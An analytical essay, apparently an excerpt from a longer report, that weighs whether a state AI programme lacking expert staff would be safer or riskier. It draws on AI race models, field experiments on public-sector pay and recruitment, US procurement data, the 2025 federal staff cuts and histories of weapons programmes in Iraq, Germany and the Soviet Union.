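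These results depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this too strong and add an element of luck. In their model, the chance of winning depends on the difference in scores and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. With *m* = 50, a lead of 0.1 gives a 99% chance of winning. With *m* = 6, it gives only 65%, so a team gains less by giving up safety for a small lead.

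In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Making teams' capabilities public is worse than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the main example. At lower values it is better, because weak teams no longer take pointless risks in the mistaken belief that they are close.

Decisiveness is probably lower when building the technology takes rare expertise or a long search for ideas that work, and higher when progress comes from scaling up known methods. The more the labs' lead depends on tacit knowledge, the less a rival can gain by skimping on safety. This gives some protection against an inexpert state programme that takes risks to make up for its lack of skill, but it would disappear if the programme acquired that knowledge in the form of a finished model.

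A government short of experts may also misjudge its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the missile race of the 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Officials who could not evaluate a foreign lab's claims about its models could make the same mistake and rush to catch up with a rival that was behind.

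Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both teams run dangerous tests during the race, the loser's safety also matters. For the pair in the table with an enmity of 0.6 and an advantage of 0.3, counting the two safety levels of 0.5 and 0.2 equally would give an overall safety of 0.35 and raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 65%. The teams would then cut safety further, because each would take the whole loss of speed from its own precautions but get only part of the benefit. An inexpert programme that is losing the race could therefore cause a disaster through its own work, whereas in the original model it could do harm only in other ways.

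### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology. Stafford and colleagues assume that a state's knowledge limits how powerful a version it can deploy, and that the risk of disaster rises as the version approaches that limit. A state that knows more can therefore deploy a given version more safely. They also assume that the technology is completely safe at the highest of three levels of knowledge, though dropping this assumption changes the results little.

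Winning is worth 0 to a state, losing is worth −*e* and a disaster is worth −1. Consider a state that is sure to lose if it waits. Deploying now gives it a chance *w* of winning, which would spare it a loss of *e*, and a chance *d* of disaster, which would cost it a further 1 − *e*. It gains by gambling if:

*w* × *e* > *d* × (1 − *e*)

One illustration uses a disaster risk of 11% for a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge. The state would gamble if it had more than a 7% chance of winning at an enmity of 0.6, but would need a 26% chance at an enmity of 0.3.

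A state that is far behind waits because it has almost no chance of winning. One with moderate skill gambles, and one that has caught up can be more careful because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* states in its public summary that the shared risk can fall if a capable laggard catches up with a bitter rival. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a close race is the most dangerous kind. The results differ because, in the newer model, the laggard can win or cause a disaster itself, and both states can wait until they know more.

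If Stafford and colleagues are right, improving a state programme from very poor to mediocre could increase the risk of disaster, even though making it excellent would reduce that risk. A government that hired enough engineers to compete but not enough to understand its own system would be in the worst position. However, a single quantity in their theory determines both power and safety, so a state can never deploy a system beyond its own knowledge. A programme with a seized AI model could, and its chance of disaster would presumably be higher than that of any state in the theory.

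Expertise can also encourage officials to take more risks. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both the leader and the laggard hold back their most powerful versions if deploying them carries a risk above about 20%. If safety research cuts this risk below 17%, both always deploy them, and the overall chance of disaster can rise. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related scenario in which the systems companies deploy are as risky after a safety breakthrough as before it. In the simple formula, better alignment work would lower *f* but raise *r*, because officials would go ahead more often. Stafford and colleagues find that this problem is smaller between bitter rivals, who would deploy risky systems anyway.

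Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors who fall behind take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Their choices depended on early momentum, their opponent's actions and fear of falling behind, as well as their attitude to risk. But the risk fell only on the person who took it, as it did in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of AI races. People might be more careful, or less, if a disaster would also destroy their rival. The participants also did not have to answer to a government.

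*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a deal in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology in return. An inexpert state might find this attractive because it would get knowledge it could not easily produce itself. Each side would still need people who could tell whether the other was keeping its promise.

### Skill at safety

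The race models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues do not give teams separate levels of skill at safety and capability. In the first two, any team can be perfectly safe by accepting a lower score, so it needs no alignment expertise. These models can show how a lack of talent makes a rival more or less careful, but not how it causes people who are trying to build a safe system to build a faulty one.

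A small change to the two-team example shows how much this matters. Each team's true safety is now its chosen level multiplied by a skill factor, which is 1 for an expert team and 0.5 for an inexpert one. The enmity stays at 0.6 and the leader's advantage at 0.3, and the leader is assumed to know how the weaker team sees its own chances.

| Team that lacks safety skill | Highest safety level the leader can choose | Chance of disaster |
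|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 50% |
| The weaker team, which knows it | 1 | 0% |
| The weaker team, which thinks it is expert | 0.5 | 50% |
| The leader | 0.375 | 81% |

In the second row, the weaker team could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. Its true safety would be only 0.35, which is worth less to it than the 0.4 it gets from letting an expert leader win, so it does not try, and the leader can take its time. This benefit disappears if the weaker team overestimates its skill. If the leader failed to notice and chose complete safety, the weaker team would overtake it, and the chance of disaster would be 65%.

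The last row describes a government that has seized the best model but lacks the people who understand it. Its system is more likely to fail at any chosen level of safety. Its rival also has a stronger reason to overtake it, because letting an inexpert leader win is nearly as bad as a disaster, so the leader has to be even less careful to stay ahead.

Jensen and colleagues considered a similar kind of overconfidence in a scenario where two developers are equally skilled at safety, but one wrongly thinks it is easy. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the developers disagree enough about how hard safety is, the race is safer when cheap computing power goes to the one that thinks safety is hard. This result does not hold if every developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, a state programme whose officials underestimated the difficulty of safety would be a poor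 recipient of a large computing budget, and officials who lack expertise are probably more likely to underestimate it.

They also found that a large enough subsidy for one developer makes the race almost completely safe, while a small one can make it more dangerous. They computed these results for selected values and did not prove them in general. They varied the developers' skill at performance and beliefs about safety, but always gave them equal actual skill at safety.

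Newer work mostly makes the same simplification. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that all players learn about safety at the same rate and leaves unequal investment to a companion paper. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assigns the same 15% chance of catastrophe to any state that races towards superintelligence. It also describes a situation called Subversion, in which the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the weaker state were also worse at safety, 15% would understate its risk, and the pause would leave development to the state less able to do it safely.

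*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers the most direct theoretical support for a state programme. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and more resources go to speed when there are more companies. A cautious public project can help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, such a project would be a safer route to the technology and would encourage private competitors to be more careful.

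This finding depends on the public project turning its resources into safety about as well as a company would. If safety were proportional to skill times safety spending, a government project with the same total budget as a lab but a third of its skill would get only two thirds as much safety, even if it spent twice as much on safety. Competitors might still slow down if they believed the project was cautious, so an inexpert public project could make the companies safer while being dangerous itself.

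### Knowing when to stop

The early models also leave out the possibility that competitors watch each other and stop together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes this criticism of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams choose once and at the same time. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two companies keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Further progress raises their profits but also the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each company prefers to stop if the other does.

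If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would no longer gain from continuing alone if it believed its rival would make no more progress. At that point, the proportional increase in profits from going a little further equals the rate at which disaster strikes.

Both companies in the model know the true risk, but inexpert officials would not. If officials estimated the risk at half its real value, they would continue until the real rate of disaster was twice the growth in profits. Officials who did not listen to their engineers could make this mistake even if those engineers were excellent.

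*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes another model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which companies choose how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. In this model, competitors find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. If the threshold rises because of safety research, an inexpert programme benefits from being slow only to the extent that someone else is doing that research.

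In *Racing to Ruin*, there are also equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain if companies take too long to find out that a rival has stopped. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each company to wait until it has seen the other stop. If each company also suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop, disaster is certain when trust is low enough. To detect a halt in AI development, a government would need people who could tell a real pause from a training run under another name, and the rival would need to trust that those people could do so.

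## Experiments and natural experiments on pay and competence in public services

The models of technology races assume that a team can be short of talent and that the shortage affects its work. Economists have tested both assumptions in hospitals, village health posts and government purchasing offices. None of this research concerns AI, but it covers most of the argument, from the effect of a pay ceiling on safety to the mistakes made by an office with less competent staff.

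### Pay ceilings and patient deaths

In England's public hospitals, nurses' pay was almost the same across the country, although other wages varied widely. Hospitals in prosperous cities therefore paid nurses much less than they could earn in other local jobs, while hospitals in poorer regions paid relatively well. Propper and van Reenen (2010), in *Can Pay Regulation Kill?*, treated this as a natural experiment, a study that uses an accident of policy instead of random assignment. They used several years of data on all English hospitals to examine how local outside wages were related to deaths among emergency heart attack patients.

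A 10% higher outside wage was associated with a 7% higher death rate. At that rate, a hypothetical 150 deaths per 1,000 patients would rise to about 160. Setting pay nationally also increased total deaths, so any benefit to hospitals in low-wage areas was smaller than the harm to those in high-wage areas.

The General Schedule creates a similar problem between occupations. Two GS-15 employees in Washington earn about the same even if a company would pay one of them several times as much, so the government should have the most trouble hiring in fields where companies pay best. The English results suggest that this can lead to worse service as well as unfilled vacancies.

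Wages were not randomly assigned to regions, however, and places where they rise quickly may also have growing populations, expensive housing and crowded hospitals. Researchers can account for lasting differences between places by following the same hospitals over time, but this doesn't account for other changes that accompany higher wages. A higher death rate could also come from less skilled nurses, too few nurses or heavy use of temporary staff, and each has a different remedy.

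A hospital can't postpone treating a heart attack until it has hired better nurses, so a staff shortage soon leads to deaths. A state AI programme could delay its work until it had hired the people it needed. Slow treatment is dangerous for heart attack patients, so it is unclear from the deaths whether the hospitals made more mistakes or simply took longer.

### Higher pay and motivated applicants

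If low pay does this much harm, the obvious remedy is to raise salaries. A common objection is that high salaries attract people who care about money and put off those who care about the work. That effect would be a serious problem for an AI programme that depended on staff being willing to report faults.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) used a recruitment drive for public jobs in Mexico to test whether higher pay attracts less motivated applicants. The salary announced varied at random across recruitment sites, and applicants took exams that measured intelligence, personality and motivation. According to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the sample was 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities. Higher salaries attracted more able applicants, who were no less motivated.

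In the experiment's second stage, the researchers randomised the job offers. Higher pay made people more likely to accept. The elasticity of labour supply was about 2, which means that a 1% higher wage brings in about 2% more workers. If that applied to federal AI jobs, a raise of 28%, roughly the most that current rules allow above the GS-15 ceiling, would bring in about 65% more recruits. Applicants were much less likely to accept jobs that were far away or in worse-off municipalities, but higher wages narrowed the gap.

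The main weakness is that the exams measured applicants' traits and not their later work. Applicants also have a reason to appear public-spirited on motivation tests.

A trial in Uganda, reported in *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno 2019), gave a less encouraging result. BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation, was recruiting women part-time to visit households, teach them about health and sell them products such as soap and pain relievers. Deserranno varied the monthly earnings on the leaflets advertising the job. One version promised "up to" 200,000 Ugandan shillings (about $59), another "up to" 30,000 ($9) and the third "at least" 7,000 ($2). All three were accurate, because earnings differed that much among women already doing the job.

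The recruitment trial covered 4,863 women, and higher advertised pay attracted 36% more applicants. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when the advertised pay was high. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that recruits from the high-pay group carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers. They were also about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years, which implies that about a third left, compared with a fifth of the low-pay group.

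Deserranno argues that candidates treated the pay as information about the job. In a separate trial with 6,845 women, 40.3% of the comparison group thought the job was more about making money than helping people. The share was 6.9 percentage points higher among women who saw the highest pay figure. This effect should be weaker when candidates already know what a job involves. A classified AI programme could tell candidates little about the work in advance, so they might infer a lot about it from an unusually high salary.

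Some of the Ugandan recruits probably left because they were disappointed by their pay. The leaflets changed what women expected to earn but not what the job paid, and a woman who had hoped for $59 a month might have made $9. A government that paid the salary it advertised would avoid this problem.

### The importance of choosing well

The most detailed of these experiments took place in Zambia in 2010, when the health ministry created a new civil service job for rural health workers. The ministry wanted two workers for each of 167 communities. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly split 48 districts into two equal groups. Posters for the job in one group used the phrase "boost your career" and mentioned promotion to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. Posters in the other group read, "Want to serve your community?"

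All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects. To check that this had removed the difference in incentives, the researchers asked each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards describing the job's benefits, once on arrival and again 22 months later. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities, but the second time the two groups gave similar answers. Any difference in their work was therefore probably due to who had applied.

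| Outcome | Career districts compared with community districts |
|---|---|
| Household visits | 29% more |
| Community meetings | Twice as many |
| Births at the health centre | 30% more |
| Children attending health checks | 24% more |
| Polio immunisations | 20% more |
| Share of children under five who were underweight | 25% lower |

The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the most able applicants in both groups were equally public-spirited, and selection panels mostly hired the most able. Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model of the decision to apply. In a simplified version, people apply if *s* + *M* is greater than *V*, where *s* is how much they value helping others, *M* is the job's material benefits and *V* is the value of their best alternative, which rises with ability.

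Suppose that motivation, *s*, runs from 0 to 7. If benefits, *M*, are 3, someone with an alternative worth 8 applies only if *s* is above 5. If *M* rises to 5, that person applies if *s* is above 3, so applicants of that ability are less motivated on average. But the ablest applicants still need an *s* close to 7 to turn down their other options, which can now be worth just under 12 instead of just under 10. Higher benefits therefore bring in more talent without reducing motivation if the employer picks the ablest applicants, but they reduce motivation somewhat if it picks at random.

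This may help explain the result in Uganda, where even the leaflet advertising the highest pay attracted only about three applicants per vacancy, leaving BRAC's recruiters little choice. A state programme could have the same problem if few alignment experts applied, or a different one if many people applied but its managers could not tell which were good. In either case, raising salaries could attract many more applicants without much improving the staff.

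The model also fits the fact that the early government AI institutes hired some excellent people on low pay, though it predicts few such recruits.

The Zambian experiment tested career incentives under favorable conditions. Only 4.4% of the local population was qualified to apply, and just over half of those people were out of work or in unpaid jobs. Frontier AI researchers are in a very different position. The recruitment posters also advertised promotion and civil servant status, and did not mention pay. By 2019, only five of the original 307 workers had applied for higher-level training, so most had not followed the careers the posters advertised.

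A later experiment in Sierra Leone gave less support to recruitment as a remedy. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues studied agricultural extension workers, who advise farmers. The project was motivated partly by the late response to Ebola. Financial incentives and community monitoring made a difference, with little loss of motivation, but the researchers had "no good news" on recruitment. Ashraf and colleagues cite a study of Indian civil servants who became more effective when their promotion prospects were better. Pay and careers may therefore affect the effort of existing staff at least as much as they affect who applies.

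These experiments support raising pay, but only for employers who can recognise good candidates and have enough of them to choose from. They are weaker evidence that a government short of experts could fix the shortage by paying more, because it would need experts to assess the candidates.

### Competence and delays in federal contracts

A weak office could be slower, make more mistakes or both, and the case for preferring an inexpert AI programme depends on how much of each to expect. US federal contracts provide useful evidence because the government records each project's due date, its completion date and how often the parties changed the terms. These contracts also resemble the most likely forms of a state AI programme, in which officials would supervise companies.

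*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) examines 122,533 service and construction contracts that 96 federal bureaus awarded between 2010 and 2015. It measures competence by employees' answers to a survey question about the overall quality of their unit's work. The average contract was supposed to last 244 days but took 486, and its cost rose from about $532,000 to $892,000.

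A simple comparison would suggest that competence doesn't help or even does harm. In this table, a cost or time score of 1 means that contracts met their original terms, and 0.5 means that they cost twice as much or took twice as long as planned.

| Agency | Staff rating of competence | Cost score | Time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| NASA | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
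| Department of Veterans Affairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Department of Justice | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The two agencies with the best ratings had the worst overruns, probably because they take on much harder procurements. Judging an AI programme by how often it misses deadlines can be misleading for the same reason.

Decarolis and colleagues tried to separate the effect of competence from that of contract difficulty by using deaths among employees. The sudden loss of an important colleague disrupts an office but is unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts. The researchers recorded whether a bureau had lost a relatively young and well-paid employee that year (49 or under and earning at least $50,000), and whether any of its white-collar staff had died in the state where the contractor was working. Bureaus with such deaths had lower competence ratings and worse contract results. If the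 deaths affected contracts only by lowering competence, the two differences together show how much competence affects contract results.

By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in a bureau's competence cut days of delay by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and renegotiations by about half. If every bureau had been as competent as NASA's John Glenn Research Center, which was at the 90th percentile, the government would have saved an estimated $2.6 billion a year.

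If a loss of competence has an equal and opposite effect, the average contract would take about 56 days longer, an 11% increase in its total duration, and renegotiations would rise by about half. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI programme's chance of building a dangerous system by a given date (*r*) is proportional to its speed, and that its chance of a bad failure (*f*) is proportional to the number of renegotiations. Then *r* would fall by about 10% and *f* would rise by about 50%, so the break-even condition would fail and the risk would be about a third higher. If *f* were instead proportional to cost overruns, the risk would be about 16% higher.

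In these figures, weak offices finished nearly as quickly as strong ones but had many more problems along the way, which is evidence that incompetence does more than slow an office down. The figures do not predict anything about AI, because a renegotiated contract is usually a nuisance and sometimes a sensible response to new information. A bureau that paused a project to investigate a fault would also score worse on time.

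The size of the effect is doubtful. The method gives estimates roughly ten times as large as a standard comparison that adjusts for the type and size of contract. A death could also delay a contract by leaving a post vacant, without making the rest of the office less competent. For 91% of contracts, the bureau had lost at least one younger, well-paid employee that year, so this measure may partly reflect a bureau's size. The main estimates adjust for the value of a bureau's contracts but not for its number of staff.

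When Decarolis and colleagues compared each bureau only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in size, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They argue that competence ratings change too slowly for six years of data to be a fair test, and that a comparison of long-term changes agrees with their main result. An earlier study they cite, on simpler purchases, attributed 60% of the variation in what Russian public bodies paid for the same product to the officials and organisations doing the buying. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

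Competence mattered more in bureaus that awarded complex contracts and when officials had more discretion. Officials' deaths also did more damage before the award, while the bureau was still designing the contract, than during the work. In a state AI programme, the design stage would be when officials decide which tests a model must pass and who can halt its training.

Decarolis and colleagues also studied what makes a bureau competent. Employees' views on whether their colleagues cooperated accounted for 83% of the variation in competence ratings, and their views on whether their unit could recruit people with the right skills accounted for 40%. The same people answered all these questions, so employees who were happy with their office would rate it highly on everything. But if cooperation is even half as important as this suggests, a government could hire several brilliant researchers and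 still have an incompetent programme. The finding also fits the idea that people learn much of alignment by working together.

### The federal staff cuts of 2025

The Trump administration cut federal staff heavily in 2025, partly through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and many experts left. *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain* (2026) cites an analysis in *Science* that counted 10,109 people with doctorates in scientific, technical or health fields who left in a single year, or 14% of all such federal employees at the end of 2024. The count does not subtract new hires.

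The effects of the staffing cuts included delays. Housing organisations told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development had become harder to reach in time, according to Newhouse (2026), in *HUD’s staffing cuts hurt certain housing services, watchdog finds*. An annual measure of public satisfaction with federal services also fell overall for the first time in five years, according to Heckman (2026), in *Federal workforce cuts linked to lower satisfaction scores across government services*.

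Other agencies did less oversight. The case closest to overseeing a dangerous technology is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. GAO found that staff reductions had led to less oversight of the security of nuclear material, and that the agency had lost more staff than it had recently gained (Newhouse, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, 2026). Inspectors general have also published fewer reports, and their average office in a cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024 (Newhouse, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, 2026).

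This matters because an organisation that inspects less can keep working at its old speed. In an AI programme, a delay in training would lower *r*, but fewer safety reviews would raise *f* and might save time. A manager short of staff and facing a deadline will find it easier to drop a review than to stop the project.

The consequences may also take years to appear. An agency such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can seem to manage well with fewer people until the next large hurricane. GAO found that FEMA had cut staff without considering how this would affect its response to future disasters (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*).

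The evidence so far mostly compares conditions before and after staff left, so it does not separate the effect of losing them from the effects of new leaders, new policies or low morale. It also concerns the number of employees more than their skill. Morale was poor. In the second quarter of 2025, federal workers were 15 percentage points less likely than state and local workers to be very satisfied with their jobs, according to Gallup data reported in Semafor's *Federal workers’ mood sank under DOGE, poll finds*. Low morale could damage cooperation even among experts who stayed.

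*DOGE Days at the USPTO?*, by Schwartz and Cotropia, compares how unionised patent examiners, who have strong job protection, and non-union staff at the same office responded to DOGE's announcements of large cuts. Both groups heard the same news, but the non-union staff were in more danger of losing their jobs. The comparison is a good way to measure how job insecurity affects productivity, but it would not show what happens when an office loses its best people.

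### From nurses and contract officers to AI researchers

The pay gap in AI is far larger than any in these studies. Propper and van Reenen's estimate is for a 10% difference in outside wages, whereas an average employee at a frontier lab costs several times what a federal researcher does. Extrapolating from their result to a gap that wide would be guesswork. Most people willing to give up that much pay to work in government may already have done so, in which case a further rise in lab pay would change little.

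The Mexican estimate probably overstates how much higher pay would help governments recruit alignment experts. A municipality hiring office workers can choose from many people with similar skills, and private employers are unlikely to raise their own pay in response. If a government raised its offers to a few hundred alignment experts, the labs could raise theirs too. Higher pay also would not increase the total number of experts in the short term.

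Public spirit may also discourage AI researchers from taking some government jobs. The Zambian health workers who cared most about their neighbours had good reason to take the job, but some of the most public-spirited AI researchers might refuse to join a military programme at any salary.

A weak health worker in one Zambian village does no harm in the next, so average skill is a good guide to the total result. In an AI programme, everyone works on the same system, so one careless engineer could introduce a serious fault, and one excellent evaluator could find a fault that a hundred others had missed. The programme's safety might depend much more on its best and worst people than on average skill, and also on whether colleagues listened to the person who found the fault.

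The greatest difference from AI safety work is that nurses and contract officers follow settled practice and soon learn when they have failed. Doctors know how to treat a heart attack, and hospitals count the patients who die. The Zambian panels could look at exam results and interview candidates for a job whose duties everyone understood. Nobody has a similar list of what a good alignment researcher does, and a model with a hidden fault may pass every test. A weak programme might therefore look as successful as a strong one for years, and nothing would prompt its managers to slow down or hire better people.

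Experts may also have less of an advantage where practice is unsettled, which would strengthen the case for delay. The finding that competence matters most for complex contracts suggests instead that skill matters more as work becomes less routine. But even NASA's contract officers can consult decades of rules and past projects, and they are buying things that someone knows how to build.

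## Case histories of weapons programmes that lacked experts

The weapons programmes of the twentieth century are closer to advanced AI than the work of nurses or contract officers, which somebody already understands, because governments gathered scientists to build something new, usually in secret and often in a hurry. But there were few such programmes, and historians mostly study those that ended in a famous success or failure. Countries that lacked experts also tended to lack money, equipment or stable government, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of expertise.

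### Nuclear programmes that took longer

In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counted 17 countries that had set out to build nuclear weapons. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after an average of about 17 years. Six had failed, and the outcome of Iran's programme was still uncertain.

Later nuclear weapons programmes took longer than earlier ones, even though knowledge and equipment spread widely over those decades. Hymans, a political scientist, thinks this was because their rulers managed scientists badly. Weapons research needs large numbers of skilled people to cooperate and think for themselves, and rulers who relied on fear and bribery got blame-shifting and corruption. He rejects poverty as the main cause, because China built a bomb soon after a famine while oil-rich Iraq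 and Libya failed. He also notes that governments began to enforce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seriously only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began.

Later programmes had other disadvantages, such as the need to hide from foreign intelligence services. Hymans concedes that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure, and a historian who knows that a programme failed may find signs of bad management more easily. If his explanation is nevertheless correct, a success rate of three in nine settled cases, compared with seven in seven, would cut the chance of building a dangerous system to a third. Under the break-even condition, such a programme would be safer unless the chance of a bad failure more than tripled.

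### Iraq from 1981 to 1991

Iraq had capable nuclear scientists, so its failure shows what can happen when a state misuses its experts. Before 1981, Saddam Hussein jailed one leading scientist and put another, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest for objecting. After Israel bombed Iraq's half-built Osiraq reactor in 1981, Saddam released Jafar and put him back in charge of the nuclear programme, which became a dedicated weapons project. According to Hymans, it went well at first because the attack had stirred the scientists' national pride.

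In the mid-1980s, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took control of the programme. He set impossible deadlines and made scientists compete by repeating work that others had already finished. When progress seemed to stall, he demanded technical changes that made much of the earlier work useless. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led one of the teams, how long it would take to get its first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, so he said one year. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part cracked on the first test run.

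Iraq had spent ten years and $1 billion on its nuclear weapons project without producing any weapons-grade uranium when the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors later found large, well-equipped secret facilities. Hymans thinks a motivated professional team could probably have built a bomb with that equipment within a couple of years, but by 1991 Iraq's scientists were exhausted, cynical and divided. His view contradicts the common belief in Washington that Iraq had been only months from a bomb.

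Kamel's bullying slowed the work and kept him from getting an honest estimate from his own staff. An American or British programme would not jail its scientists, but it could set a deadline they knew was impossible and punish those who said so. Staff in such a programme might also keep quiet about a fault in a model, so bad management could make the programme more dangerous as well as slower.

War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* puts more of the blame on the state as a whole. It argues that dictators such as Saddam weaken formal institutions to keep power for themselves, which leaves the state with few ways to manage a complex technical project. If this is the main reason they failed, Iraq's experience is less relevant to a country with strong institutions, where scientists and contractors can usually appeal to someone other than the leader.

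China's experience fits both explanations. Mao Zedong pushed hard for a bomb, but Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser, had the freedom to run the programme, according to a Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book (2013). The programme tested a device after about five years. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), Hymans said that the Communist Party was sometimes able to restrain Mao, whereas nothing protected Iraqi scientists from Saddam. Once Mao had overcome the party in the Cultural Revolution, the nuclear programme quickly deteriorated, and it did not recover until about a decade after his death.

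Argentina's experience shows how hard it is for a government without experts to choose them. After the Second World War, President Juan Perón recruited scientists from defeated Germany and chose an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, to lead his nuclear programme. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. The claim was false, and Perón realised this only when people around the world laughed at it. Officials hiring for a state AI programme could check a candidate's record at a frontier lab, but they would struggle to evaluate claims about secret work.

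Buying the technology did not help much either. Libya bought everything the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan had to offer, but much of it was still in packing crates when inspectors arrived after Libya gave up its programme in 2003. A finished AI model is much easier to use, so the delays Hymans describes would give little protection against a government that lacked experts but had seized or stolen one.

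### Biological weapons and teams that could not work together

The need for tacit knowledge also hindered states that tried to make biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) drew on archives and extensive interviews with scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes. She found that biological weapons were difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and programmes rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent. In an earlier article (2012), she argued that a state may fail even after gathering the necessary information and experts.

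Much of the trouble was organisational. Her chapter on the United States is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure", and the one on the Soviet Union is called "failed integration". An ISSF roundtable on the book describes an American programme with no unified management, very poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and generally low priority. American scientists made discoveries, but the programme could not turn them into what the military wanted.

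A consortium of AI labs could have similar trouble. Each company has its own software and working habits, and its staff know which colleague to ask when something goes wrong. A government that moved these staff into one project could break up the teams that share this knowledge. The project would probably slow down, but its staff would also find it harder to warn one another about faults.

A weapons programme can be dangerous even if it disappoints its sponsors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

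### Germany after the dismissals

Germany is the clearest case of a state that drove its experts away. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists, and others it considered politically unreliable, from the universities. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these dismissals to measure how much research depends on people, and the Allied bombing of the Second World War to measure how much it depends on physical capital such as buildings.

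A 10% loss of scientific staff reduced research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and losing the best scientists did the most harm. A 10% loss of physical capital to bombing reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. Only the loss of staff had a long-run effect.

A summary of the paper on an LSE blog includes the caveat that science now relies much more on expensive equipment. That is especially true of AI, where a lab without enough computing power cannot train a frontier model however good its researchers are. But a state programme could buy computers much faster than it could replace experienced researchers. The German results suggest that if clearance rules excluded a third of a lab's research staff, the loss could last for many years.

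Waldinger measured scientific output in general, and it is much harder to say whether the dismissals were the reason Germany never built the bomb. Otto Hahn, who discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, stayed in Germany, as did Werner Heisenberg, one of the best theoretical physicists in the world. Germany also started early. Officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, and the war office started a project immediately afterwards (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). But the German government never committed to the project on anything like the American scale, so the project might have failed even if Germany had kept all its scientists.

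The expertise that Germany's enemies gained from the dismissals may have mattered more than the expertise Germany lost. Hans Bethe lost his university post in 1933 and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. Rudolf Peierls, who had also left Germany, helped persuade the British government that a bomb was possible. Similarly, an AI researcher who refused to join a state programme and stayed at a competing lab would widen the gap between the two more than one who left the field, because the lab would keep the researcher's skills.

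### Mayak and the cost of Soviet speed

The Soviet Union is the best example of a weapons programme that lacked safety knowledge and still moved quickly. American officials expected the first Soviet bomb in 1954 or 1955, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. Spies had supplied American designs, and uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, as Ord notes. The programme also had excellent physicists, but it was much weaker in radiation protection, and its leaders were prepared to injure many people to save time.

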